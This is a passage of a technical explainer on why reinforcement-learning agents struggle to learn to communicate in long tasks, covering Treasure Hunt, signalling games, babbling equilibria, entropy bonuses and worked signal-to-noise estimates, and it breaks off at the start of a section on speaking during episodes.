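# Why learning to communicate is hard in long reinforcement learning tasks, and the proposed fixes

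## Agents, messages and long episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make rewarded choices more often. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together in the same environment. Researchers sometimes give them a message channel, which lets one agent send symbols or numbers that another receives as part of its next observation. The messages have no preset meaning. If the agents learn to use them to solve their task, researchers call this emergent communication. It emerges easily in some short guessing games. But in tasks that run for tens or hundreds of steps, where the agents must also move, remember and act, they often ignore the channel, even when a few symbols would raise every agent's reward.

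### A treasure hunt for two

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) introduces Treasure Hunt, a task with most of the features that matter here. It takes place on a grid 24 squares wide and 18 high, with a corridor along the top and another along the bottom. Four shafts drop from the top corridor and stop just short of the bottom one, and a treasure lies at the foot of one of them. Each agent sees only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. The agent in the bottom corridor, the finder, can spot the treasure by walking beneath the shafts but cannot reach it. The agent at the top, the collector, can reach the treasure but has to go about a dozen squares down a shaft to learn whether it is there. When the collector steps onto the treasure, both agents receive a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears at the foot of a random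 shaft. An episode, which is one complete play of the task, lasts 500 steps. On every step each agent also sends one of five symbols, which is enough for the finder to tell the collector which of the four shafts holds the treasure.

An agent's observation is whatever it receives on a given step, here its block of squares and the other agent's last symbol. Its actions are the moves open to it: four directions, or standing still. Its policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what it has observed into probabilities over actions. The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

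$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a treasure 20 steps away is worth 0.82 of its full value and one 200 steps away is worth 0.13, so a message that helps only much later brings its sender little discounted reward. The agents have something worth telling each other because neither sees the whole grid, a condition called partial observability.

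The general form of such a task is a partially observable Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each agent $i$, a set of environment actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ and a separate set of messages $\mathcal{M}^i$. At step $t$ the agent receives its partial view $o^i_t$ and the messages that the others sent at step $t-1$. It then picks an action $a^i_t$ from one policy and a message $m^i_t$ from another. The current state and the agents' actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A message directly changes only what another agent observes next, and sending it carries no penalty, so it is what game theorists call cheap talk. Treasure Hunt is also fully cooperative, meaning that both agents always receive the same reward. An agent is the speaker for messages it sends and the listener for messages it receives, so one agent may be both.

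### How the agents learn

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode, drawing each action at random from its policy's current probabilities. The algorithm then goes back over the choices and shifts the network's parameters $\theta$ along

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\, R,$$

which makes each chosen action more probable in proportion to the return $R$ that followed it. Over many episodes, choices that tend to precede high returns win out. Actor-critic methods, a common refinement, also learn an estimate of the return to expect, and credit a choice only with the surplus over that estimate. None of this requires knowing why a return was high. That is convenient, and it is also where the trouble starts. In one episode of Treasure Hunt the two agents make 1,000 moves and send 1,000 symbols, and a single stream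 of rewards has to sort the useful ones from the rest. This is the problem of credit assignment: working out which earlier action or message, by which agent, caused a reward. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) names sparse and noisy reward as the reason that assigning credit to messages is hard.

Q-learning takes a different route. The agent estimates how good each action is and then acts on the estimates. Write $Q(o,a)$ for the return to expect from taking action $a$ after observing $o$ and choosing well from then on. After a step that yields reward $r$ and a new observation $o'$, the estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a better-informed target:

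$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right].$$

Suppose the collector values a step down the shaft at 2.0, the step earns no reward, and the best action on the next square has a value of 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 2.7, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 2.07. Repeated visits gradually raise the values of the steps leading to the treasure. A deep Q-network stores these estimates in a neural network instead of a table. The agent usually takes the highest-valued action, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set the chance of a random choice at 5% and had their agents choose messages by the same procedure as moves.

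Policy-gradient agents usually explore with the help of an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is:

$$H(m) = -\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m).$$

An agent that sends symbols A and B equally often has a message entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the agent sends A nine times in ten, and to zero if it always sends A. The entropy bonus adds a small reward for unpredictability so that the policy does not settle on the first thing that works. An agent that has stopped sending B can never find out what B might achieve. Eccles and colleagues point out that when the bonus is applied to messages, it also pushes the speaker towards sending noise.

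The collector also has to remember the message. Each message appears in only one observation, but the collector may need another twenty steps, through squares that look much alike, before it can act on the message. The usual solution is a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers (the hidden state) from step to step and updates it with each new observation, so that the vector comes to summarise the agent's history.

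Histories multiply quickly, though. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counts the deterministic policies open to one agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations over $H$ steps:

$$|A|^{(|O|^H - 1)/(|O| - 1)}.$$

With two actions and two observations, an agent has 2 possible policies for a single step, 128 for three steps and about 2.1 billion for five. For a pair of agents, the number of joint policies is the square of this. Learning algorithms do not try every policy one by one, so the count overstates the practical difficulty, but it gives a fair idea of how much each extra step enlarges the problem.

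### Training apart and training together

Under independent training, each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. The finder's environment therefore includes the collector, and that environment changes as the collector learns. The same symbol starts to lead to different results, and what the finder learned earlier becomes outdated.

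Centralised training relaxes the separation between agents while they learn. They may share parameters, gradients or a value estimate based on full information. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own observations and incoming messages. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that the approach has no formal definition, and counts as centralised any information or coordination that is available during learning but not during execution. The assumption that agents can share in this way is harmless when one laboratory trains a whole team of robots in a simulator, but it fails when agents must learn after deployment, alongside partners whose internals they cannot inspect.

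The kind of message also affects how agents can learn to communicate. A discrete message is a symbol, or a string of symbols, from a fixed list. A continuous message is a vector of real numbers. With continuous messages, a training algorithm can pass the listener's error back through the message into the speaker's network and so work out how the message should have differed. This is called differentiable communication, and it needs centralised training. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, argue that it in effect turns the agents into one large network. With discrete symbols and independent training, the speaker gets only the reward, which shows whether something went well or badly but not what message would have been better. Some methods approximate symbols with continuous values during training, so a discrete channel does not by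 itself rule out passing gradients.

### Guessing games

Much of the optimism about emergent communication comes from a far simpler setting, the referential game, in which a speaker describes something that only it knows and a listener must identify it. The agents do nothing else, and the game ends after one or a few turns. Referential games descend from the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the standard version. Nature picks one of $N$ states. The sender sees the state and sends one of $N$ signals. The receiver sees only the signal and picks one of $N$ acts. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

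The signals have no meaning of their own. With three states, the sender might use signal 3 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2 and signal 1 for state 3, and if the receiver decodes them accordingly, both win every time. Any of the six one-to-one assignments would work equally well. Lewis calls such a perfect match a signalling system, and the players need to settle on the same one.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two neural networks learned to communicate by playing a game. Both saw the same pair of photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of object. The sender knew which picture was the target and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the pictures in random order and had to pick the target. The networks shared no parameters and learned by REINFORCE from success or failure alone. After 50,000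 training games, they succeeded 99–100% of the time in every configuration, and one type of sender used only two symbols.

Games of this type form the largest group in the survey *Emergent Language* (2024), well ahead of gridworlds. They are also easier to evaluate than longer tasks. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues explain in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) that when agents can only send and receive signals, a rise in success almost has to come from better communication. When agents can also act on the world, one team may outscore another just because it moves better.

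### Signalling, listening and information

Lowe and colleagues therefore separate two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that the speaker's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the listener's behaviour depends on the messages it receives. Either can occur without the other, in which case no useful information gets across. A finder that sends symbol 3 whenever the treasure is in the rightmost shaft shows positive signalling, even if the collector ignores the message. A collector that turns left when it receives symbol 2 shows positive listening, even if the finder picks its symbols at random.

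Mutual information puts a number on such dependence. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. For a message $m$ and the speaker's observation $x$,

$$I(m;x) = H(m) - H(m \mid x),$$

where $H(m \mid x)$ is the entropy that remains in the message once $x$ is known. Take a treasure that lies left or right with equal probability and a speaker with two symbols, A and B:

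| What the speaker does | $H(m)$ | $H(m \mid x)$ | $I(m;x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends A for left and B for right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Does the same, but errs one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Picks A or B by coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always sends A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect speaker and the coin-tosser both use their symbols equally often, so their messages have the same entropy. Once the treasure's position is known, the perfect speaker's messages have no entropy left, while the coin-tosser's have as much as before. Replacing the speaker's observation with the listener's action in the same formula gives a rough measure of listening, although such scores can mislead.

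### The unused channel

Agents often fail to use a communication channel that could help them. In Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents independently, with no special encouragement to communicate. They counted a run as a success if its final reward exceeded 13, the most that any of 50 runs without communication had reached. Only 28% of the runs succeeded.

The 500 steps cannot be the whole explanation, because communication also failed in a one-step task that the same researchers tried. In that task, the speaker sees one handwritten digit, the listener sees another, and the listener must give the sum. The speaker had 20 symbols for ten digits, but none of the 50 runs learned to use them.

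Learned communication can fail even when the channel is wide enough for the task. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) simulated two robot arms that handle a shared object while only one of them knows the target. Each message carried 2 bits, enough to pick one of four symbols. The arms succeeded 94% of the time with a hand-written speaker but only 56% with a learned one. With no messages they succeeded 49% of the time, so the learned speaker's small advantage over 25 runs could be due to chance. When Chauhan and Bera restarted the learned speaker with a listener that already understood the hand-written code, success rose to 86%. Some of that gain may have come from the trained movements the restarted agents inherited and from their doubled training, but the result still shows that a learned speaker can use those 2 bits well. In another of their tasks, an aerial observer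 had to direct a ground vehicle that it could not touch. The learned channel worked in 98% of cases there without any such help, so learned communication can also succeed in a task of many steps.

The agents fail to find the code in the first place. Foerster and colleagues had described the obstacle ten years earlier. Sending a useful message increases reward only if the listener already responds well to it; otherwise, the speaker learns to stop sending it. Listening helps only if messages already mean something. Both agents therefore have to change together, which makes this a joint exploration problem. If neither does, they can settle into an uninformative equilibrium, in which the speaker sends noise, the listener ignores it, and neither gains by changing alone.

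## Why the learning signal disappears in a one-bit task

The joint exploration problem appears even in a game simple enough to solve with school algebra. A speaker sees a fair bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of two symbols. A listener sees only the symbol and guesses the bit. Both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that agents with a shared code earn 1, while agents without a channel earn 0.5 on average. The arithmetic below covers the stage between these two cases, when the agents are still learning, and is this report's own except where a source is named.

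### Two agents, one product

Suppose the speaker sends the symbol that matches the bit with probability $\tfrac12+x$, and the listener copies the symbol with probability $\tfrac12+y$. At $x=0$ the speaker is tossing a coin, and at $x=\tfrac12$ its symbol always matches. The guess is right if both agents do the matching thing or if both do the opposite, so the expected reward is

$$\left(\tfrac12+x\right)\left(\tfrac12+y\right)+\left(\tfrac12-x\right)\left(\tfrac12-y\right)=\tfrac12+2xy.$$

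The most the agents can gain by talking is the product $2xy$. The speaker's gradient, meaning the rate at which reward changes as it adjusts $x$, is $2y$, and the listener's is $2x$. If the listener guesses at random, then $y=0$ and the speaker's gradient is zero whatever it sends, so a perfect code earns no more than noise. Likewise, if the speaker sends noise, then $x=0$ and the listener's gradient is zero. When both are random, neither has any reason to change. Game theorists call this uninformative equilibrium babbling. More generally, Garrido-Merchán explains that messages do not enter the payoff, so a gradient can reach the speaker only through the listener's actions.

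The expected reward is also a product when the problem is not written symmetrically. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* (Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues) uses four separate probabilities. The speaker says X with probability $p_1$ in state 1 and $p_2$ in state 2, and the listener guesses state 1 with probability $q_X$ after hearing X and $q_Y$ after hearing Y. With a reward of +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $(p_1-p_2)(q_X-q_Y)$. Both factors start close to zero when the agents have not yet attached meanings to symbols.

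However, a zero gradient does not make an equilibrium stable. If both agents lean very slightly the same way, with $x=y=0.01$, each gradient is 0.02, so $x$ and $y$ increase and the gradients grow with them. The reward surface is a saddle that rises if $x$ and $y$ move together and falls if they move apart. Agents that follow the exact gradient will reach the code in which each symbol matches its bit if $x+y$ starts above zero, and the reversed code, which earns the same reward, if it starts below. They end up acting at random only if $x+y$ starts at exactly zero.

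Real learners learn from sampled outcomes instead of following exact gradients, but sampling is enough in this game. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) reports a proof by Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov (2009) about agents that learn with urns of coloured balls. The speaker has one urn per state and the listener one per signal. Each draws a ball, acts on its colour and puts it back, adding another ball of the same colour if the listener's guess was right. With two equally likely states, the agents end up with a perfect code even if they start with one ball of each colour, so that their first choices are random.

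Larger one-turn games can trap the same learners. Hu and colleagues show that the learners may settle on codes in which one state has several signals while other states share one, and give an example that reaches 80% of the possible payoff. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, describe worse traps, in which codes for $n$ states earn only $2/n$, however large $n$ gets. In all these traps the learners still use a code, though a bad one. In the two-state game with a fair bit, learners leave total silence by chance.

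### The same bit in a long task

Now put the bit inside a longer task. Suppose the listener's guess affects the reward only with probability $q$, and the reward arrives $k$ steps after the message. The rest of the agents' income depends on other things they do. The part of the expected return that talking can change becomes

$$2q\gamma^k xy.$$

A listener that has begun to learn the right response, with $y=0.05$, copies the symbol 55% of the time. In the one-step game, the speaker's expected reward is then $2y=0.1$ higher for the right symbol than for the wrong one. With $q=0.1$, $k=50$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this gap shrinks to $2yq\gamma^k=0.1\times0.1\times0.605$, or about 0.006.

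The speaker has to detect that gap among returns that also vary for other reasons. As a rule of thumb, the number of episodes this takes is the variance of the return divided by the square of the gap. A reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 0.25, so the one-step game needs $0.25/0.1^2=25$ episodes. In the long task, other rewards vary too. If the variance of the return is 4, which is what sixteen independent coin-toss rewards would produce, the speaker needs about 109,000 episodes. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and separating the two averages by two standard errors would take sixteen times as many episodes in both cases. A policy-gradient learner doesn't test whether the averages differ, but the noise in its updates averages out at the same rate.

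| | One-step game | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the guess matters, $q$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Discount on its reward, $\gamma^k$ | 1 | 0.605 |
| Gain from a right over a wrong symbol | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Variance of the return | 0.25 | 4 |
| Episodes needed to detect the gain | about 25 | about 109,000 |

By this measure, the long task is about 4,400 times harder. A factor of 100 comes from the guess seldom mattering, 16 from the extra variance, and only 2.7 from discounting. The delay itself therefore contributes least here, contrary to how people usually talk about long-horizon problems. Longer delays would contribute more, and with $k=200$ discounting alone would multiply the number of episodes by 56. Setting $\gamma=1$, as Foerster and colleagues did, removes this factor, but then the noise in every later reward counts in full.

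A value as low as $q=0.1$ is plausible in Treasure Hunt, because a correct symbol earns nothing unless the collector then completes the whole trip to the treasure. *h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason over longer horizons, shows that when a single reward at the end depends on every step, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient for any one step is roughly proportional to the probability that the whole chain succeeds. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed in 35% of attempts. Fifty such steps all succeed in about 0.5%, so learning any one of them would take nearly seventy times as many attempts as in the ten-step chain. An untrained collector succeeds at each step much less than 90% of the time. $q$ rises as the collector learns to move, but by then the agents may have settled into doing without the channel.

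### When silence becomes stable

So far silence is merely slow to leave. An entropy bonus can make it stable. For a choice between two options close to fifty-fifty, entropy in natural logarithms is approximately $\ln 2-2x^2$. Add $\beta$ times the entropy of each agent's choice to the objective, and near the random point the gradients become

$$2q\gamma^k y-4\beta x \quad\text{for the speaker,}\qquad 2q\gamma^k x-4\beta y \quad\text{for the listener.}$$

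Set $x=y$, the direction in which a code would grow. The gain from communication pushes each agent away from random choice with strength $2q\gamma^k x$, and the bonus pushes it back with strength $4\beta x$. The bonus wins when

$$\beta>\frac{q\gamma^k}{2}.$$

That limit is 0.5 in the one-step game and about 0.03 in the long task. A bonus of 0.03 would slow the growth of a code by 6% in the one-step game, but it cancels nearly all of the growth in the long task. Above the limit, random behaviour is the only resting point, so even agents that started with a perfect code would drift back to random behaviour. Below the limit, a code can form, but more slowly. At $\beta=0.01$, the growth rate in the long task, which is already low, falls by a third.

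Other games have similar sharp thresholds. *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (2013) reports that in a class of two-agent games with several equilibria, only one remains once exploration passes a critical rate. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with enough entropy regularisation, independent learners converge quickly to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent responds to the others with some built-in randomness. The paper adds that this much regularisation keeps the result from approximating a Nash equilibrium, where every agent plays a best response. In the one-bit game with a bonus above the limit, the learners converge to purely random behaviour.

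A fee for communicating has a similar effect. In the game that Lőrincz and colleagues studied, agents could choose whether to speak or listen, and each was charged a fee for doing so. While the symbols are still meaningless, the fee outweighs the near-zero benefit of communicating, so both agents learn to stop before any meaning can form. In simulations averaged over 1,000 runs, agents that did not model each other succeeded less often as the fee rose. Garrido-Merchán argues that a small fee can help, because signals whose fee differs between types of sender can make informative communication the only equilibrium. The argument and the simulations can both be right, because the argument concerns which equilibria exist, while the simulations concern whether agents that start from noise ever reach the informative one. The second question matters more for the learning difficulty discussed here.

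### Messages worth ignoring

With a fair bit, a listener without information has nothing to lose by following a faint hint. That is a special case. Suppose instead that the bit is 1 with probability 0.7, and that the speaker's symbol matches it 60% of the time. A listener that copies the symbol is right 60% of the time. A listener that ignores it and always guesses 1 is right 70% of the time. Following only one of the symbols does not help either, because after the symbol for 0 the bit is still 1 with probability

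$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61.$$

Although the message carries information, the listener does better to ignore it until the speaker's accuracy exceeds 0.7. Below that threshold, the listener guesses 1 every time, so the speaker's gradient is exactly zero. The speaker would have to improve from 0.5 to 0.7 by chance, with no reward for getting closer.

Eccles and colleagues make this argument in general form. If a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, a listener should ignore any messages that are close enough to random. This can keep agents in the uninformative equilibrium, even though it looks unstable because an agent that uses the channel even weakly gives the other something to learn from. The argument applies to the biased bit, where the best policy without communication is always to guess 1, but not to the fair bit, where both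 guesses do equally well. They add that an entropy bonus on messages makes the problem worse. To address it, they rewarded speaking and listening separately.

The condition is probably common in long tasks. In Treasure Hunt, each shaft is equally likely to hold the next treasure, but the collector is usually nearer to one than to the others. So a hint only slightly better than chance is not worth a walk across the map.

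Hofbauer and Huttegger prove a version of this for replicator dynamics, a model of populations in which successful behaviours spread. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to communication. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, always guessing the more likely state is an equilibrium when the speaker's accuracy is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a whole region of starting points leads to it. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that individuals with a working code struggle to spread in such a population because they act on the signal even when their partner sends noise. In the example above, they would then be right half the time instead of 70% of the time.

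Random experimentation can undo the trap, depending on how often listeners experiment relative to speakers. Hofbauer and Huttegger model this by giving speakers and listeners separate, small rates of trying something else. For a prior of 0.7, their formula makes silence stable if listeners experiment less than about 0.55 times as often as speakers. Listeners that rarely try anything new don't discover that the messages have improved. This suggests that an entropy bonus does more harm when applied to the speaker than when the same bonus is applied to the listener. Their model has no steps or delays, so the 0.55 figure should not be applied to a gridworld.

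Informative communication can emerge even from a completely uninformative starting policy if the listener does not have to learn and answers with a number instead of choosing between two acts. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) models a Q-learning speaker who advises such a listener, and the two have the same interests. In the baseline setting, every policy that attracts the learner achieves at least 98% of the possible gain. The listener knows the speaker's current policy and always gives the best response to it. Because the answer is a number, a slightly informative message shifts it slightly, so there is no range of accuracy in which the listener ignores the speaker. Without these two features, the problem returns. Even with them, exploration does some harm. The listener discounts each message because it may be an experiment, the speaker exaggerates to compensate,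 and at high exploration rates the fully revealing code is no longer stable.

The argument from a single best policy does not explain everything Eccles and colleagues observed. In their digit-adding task, ten sums are about equally likely whatever digit the listener sees, so even a weak hint should help, yet every run failed. During training, the researchers calculated how much reward each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. Both quantities, which in the one-bit game would be the sizes of $x$ and $y$, stayed low throughout. Having both factors near zero seems to have been enough to stop learning, even without a threshold or a delay.

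Ten digits are also harder than one bit, because a random guess succeeds less often. In *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, Blythe and Fisch (2025) modeled agents that strengthen a link between signal and meaning after a success and weaken it after a failure. Communication grows out of noise in this model only if the number of meanings is below $1/(\lambda\alpha)$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting and $\alpha$ measures the variability that agents expect in signals. With many meanings, most early attempts fail, and the failures erase chance associations before they can grow. In their simulations $\lambda$ was 0.01 and $\alpha$ was 0.05, which puts the limit at 2,000 meanings. The formula therefore does not by itself explain a failure at ten digits, though the mechanism is consistent with one.

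### What a one-turn game leaves out

Six different causes are now on the table, and a one-turn game has only some of them.

| Cause | Where it enters the one-bit example | Present in a one-turn game? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint exploration | The product $xy$ | Yes |
| Delay | The factor $\gamma^k$ | No |
| Variance from other rewards | A variance of 4 instead of 0.25 | No |
| Non-stationary partners | $y$ changes while the speaker is learning from it | Yes, but briefly |
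| Memory | A listener that forgets the symbol has $y=0$ | No |
| Rewards obtainable without talking | A small $q$; the 70% from always guessing 1 | Only if one answer is likelier or pays more |

Of these factors, joint exploration can be removed most cleanly, by giving the speaker a listener that already understands. If the listener always copies the symbol, then $y=0.5$ and the gap between a right and a wrong symbol grows tenfold. In the long task, the number of episodes drops from 109,000 to about 1,100. Lőrincz and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that an agent with a fixed policy acts as a teacher and the other agent can learn from it. Consistent with this, Chauhan and Bera's robot arms did much better after a restart with a trained listener.

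*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) separates memory, delay and variance using two tasks with a single agent and no messages. In the passive task, the agent starts in front of a coloured square, spends 30 seconds (about 450 steps) collecting apples in another room, and then has to pick the matching colour out of four. The agent doesn't have to do anything to see the square, so the task tests almost only memory. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network did only slightly better than chance. An agent with a separate memory store, trained by reconstructing what it had seen, solved the task even with a discount factor of 0.96, which gives almost no weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps away.

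In the active version, the agent first has to find the square. Like sending a useful message, looking for the square earns no immediate reward. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with the memory store and a discount factor close to 1 learned to look. When each apple was worth one point, they learned more slowly. At five points each, with a variance of 630 in the apple rewards, every standard agent failed. The delay was the same in all three cases. In a further test, Hung and colleagues kept the average apple reward fixed and raised only its variance, and performance collapsed again. Their analysis agrees with the sum above. When the variance of the unrelated rewards is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is inversely proportional to it. Their remedy is an algorithm that credits a past moment directly when the agent later recalls it. This helps an agent that will use its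 own information, but a speaker also needs another agent to use the information.

A changing partner makes learning even harder. The figure of 109,000 episodes assumes that the listener stays at $y=0.05$ throughout, but the listener is also learning, from an equally weak signal. If $y$ drifts to −0.05, everything the speaker has learned becomes wrong. Deep Q-networks normally train repeatedly on stored episodes, a technique called experience replay. Foerster and colleagues had to switch it off because episodes recorded with an earlier version of the partner had become misleading. This gives up a lot of data in a problem that especially needs it. The partner has little time to change in a one-turn game of 25 episodes, but in a long task its movements change as well as its listening, because agents there "learn what to say as they learn how to act" (*From Grunts to Lexicons*, 2025).

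Agents can also earn reward without communicating. In the fair one-bit game, silent agents earn half the maximum and cannot improve on that. In Treasure Hunt, however, a silent collector can keep getting better at searching. Among the pairs that Eccles and colleagues trained without special encouragement, the successful 28% averaged a final reward of 14.7. The average across all pairs was 12.45, so the remaining pairs averaged about 11.6, nearly four-fifths as much as the successful ones. As their searching improved, they had less to gain from following a slightly informative message.

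## Moving a signalling game into a world where agents act

An ideal test of how movement and time affect communication would keep a signalling game's facts, symbols and learning algorithm the same, and change only whether the listener answers at once or has to walk to the answer. None of the studies below ran exactly that test, but each did part of it. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (Bogin, Geva and Berant, 2018) trained agents on a referential game and on errands in a grid. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) had a speaker guide a listener through a maze and varied when the speaker could speak. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Grunts to Lexicons*, had agents forage in pairs.

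| | Bogin and colleagues | Kalinowska and colleagues | Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5-by-5 grid with coloured objects | Mazes, the main one 7 by 7 | 5-by-5 grid with two items |
| Speaker sees | The starting grid and the goal | The whole maze, the target and the listener | Both agents speak and listen; each sees the 3-by-3 block around it and its own position |
| Listener sees | The whole grid, but not the goal | Nothing, or the three squares ahead | As above |
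| Channel | Up to 20 symbols from a list of 15, sent once at the start | One of 5 symbols per step | One of 4 symbols per step, in both directions |
| Episode | Ends at success, failure or a step limit | At most 100 steps | At most 10 or 20 steps, depending on the game |
| Runs | 3 | 10 per setting | 3 |

### One instruction, many moves

In the tasks that Bogin and colleagues designed, the speaker sees a picture of the goal, for instance two yellow blocks, and describes it before the listener moves. The listener then has to collect exactly those objects. In harder versions it may also have to paint them or carry them to the top row. The listener can see the message throughout, so it doesn't have to remember it. The speaker gets a reward of 1 if the listener completes the task. The listener gets the same reward, plus 0.1 for each object it picks up, and loses 0.1 for each step in which it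 doesn't pick one up. Both agents first practise the tasks alone with the goal in view, so they know how to act before they have to communicate.

The percentages below are success rates on 500 new grids. "Policy gradient" is an ordinary actor-critic method. The "fixed code" is a hand-made speaker that assigns each goal its own random string of symbols and never changes it. The last column shows results for the method Bogin and colleagues propose.

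| Task | Possible goals | Policy gradient | Fixed code | Consistent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential game | 40 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect one object, 3 colours | 3 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect one object, 8 colours | 8 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect one to three objects, 8 colours | 24 | 26% | 100% | 99% |
| Collect or paint one to three objects, 3 colours | 18 | 13% | 35% | 90% |
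| Collect, paint or bring one to three objects, 3 colours | 27 | 5% | 22% | 85% |

Policy gradient scores 91% in both of the top two rows, but this is only weak evidence about the effect of movement, because the two tasks differ in other ways. In the referential game, the listener only has to decide whether its own object has the same colour and shape as the speaker's, so it can often be right without understanding anything. The pictures and the number of meanings also differ.

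The interactive rows are closer to a controlled comparison because the grid, the symbols and the algorithm stay the same. Success with policy gradient falls from 78% to 26% when the goal can involve up to three objects, but that change both triples the number of goals and makes the tasks longer. The next row helps a little to separate these effects, because success still halves even though there are fewer goals, 18 instead of 24. The number of goals therefore can't be the whole problem, and the longer and more varied sequences of actions probably account for part of it.

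The comparisons within each row are the best controlled in the study, because only the speaker differs. With 24 goals, replacing the learning speaker with a fixed code raises success from 26% to 100%. The listener could therefore do the errands and learn what the strings meant, as long as their meanings didn't change, so the joint exploration problem explains nearly all of the failure here. With several kinds of errand, however, success is only 35% or 22% even with a fixed code. Bogin and colleagues attribute this to the listener's difficulty in deciphering random strings, and expect that a larger network with more training would memorise them.

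### How to make a speaker consistent

A policy-gradient speaker starts by choosing symbols almost at random. Bogin and colleagues' speaker instead scores utterances by how well they fit the goal. One part of its network turns the starting grid $w$ and the goal $g$ into a vector $h_g$. Another turns the grid and a candidate utterance $u$ into a vector $h_u$. The score is the negative distance between them:

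$$\Psi(w,g,u)=-\lVert h_g-h_u\rVert.$$

The speaker builds its utterance one symbol at a time. It tries each of the 15 symbols and keeps the one whose vector lies nearest to the goal's. It then tries each possible continuation in the same way, and stops when adding a symbol no longer brings the vector nearer. The procedure is deterministic, so from the first game, the same grid and goal produce the same utterance until training changes the network. Similar goals also tend to produce similar utterances.

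After the errand, training moves the utterance's vector according to $A=R-v$, the speaker's reward $R$ minus its predicted reward $v$. The goal's vector comes from the solo practice and stays fixed. If the prediction was 0.3 and the errand succeeded, $A$ is 0.7 and training pulls the utterance's vector towards the goal's with that weight. If the errand failed, $A$ is −0.3 and training pushes the utterance's vector away, but Bogin and colleagues halve the weight of failures, here to 0.15. The same update applies to every opening part of the utterance, because the speaker chose the utterance symbol by symbol.

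In the one-bit game of the previous section, this amounts to starting the speaker well away from $x=0$, which gives the listener a gradient to follow. Making a policy-gradient speaker less random has some of the same effect, and raised success with 24 goals from 26% to 42%. But consistency alone isn't enough. When Bogin and colleagues left the consistent speaker untrained, success was 96% with three goals but only 28% with 24, presumably because the speaker gave some different goals the same description.

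The trained speaker even beats the fixed code on the hardest errands, 85% to 22%, probably because its utterances have reusable parts. In one run that used ten symbols, "two yellow" was usually 7,0 and "two red" was 2,0, while "three yellow" was 7,3. A listener that has learned some of these utterances can guess at others, but it has to learn a random code one goal at a time. The pattern had exceptions, such as "three grey", which was just 1.

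The method assumes that the speaker already has a good internal representation of the goals, which it gained here by practising every errand alone. The speaker also sends its message before anything has happened. Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020), in *Infinite use of finite means*, also had the speaker send its message first, on a 4-by-4 grid. In the simplest task, each message had two symbols with four possible values each. Some listeners ignored the speaker, or learned a fixed sequence of moves that earned a little reward without it. With extra rewards for informative and influential messages, the agents did as well, averaged over five runs, as when the speaker passed on the instruction unchanged. The training also passed gradients through the messages, so that alone had not been enough to keep the listener from ignoring them.

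### Speaking along the way

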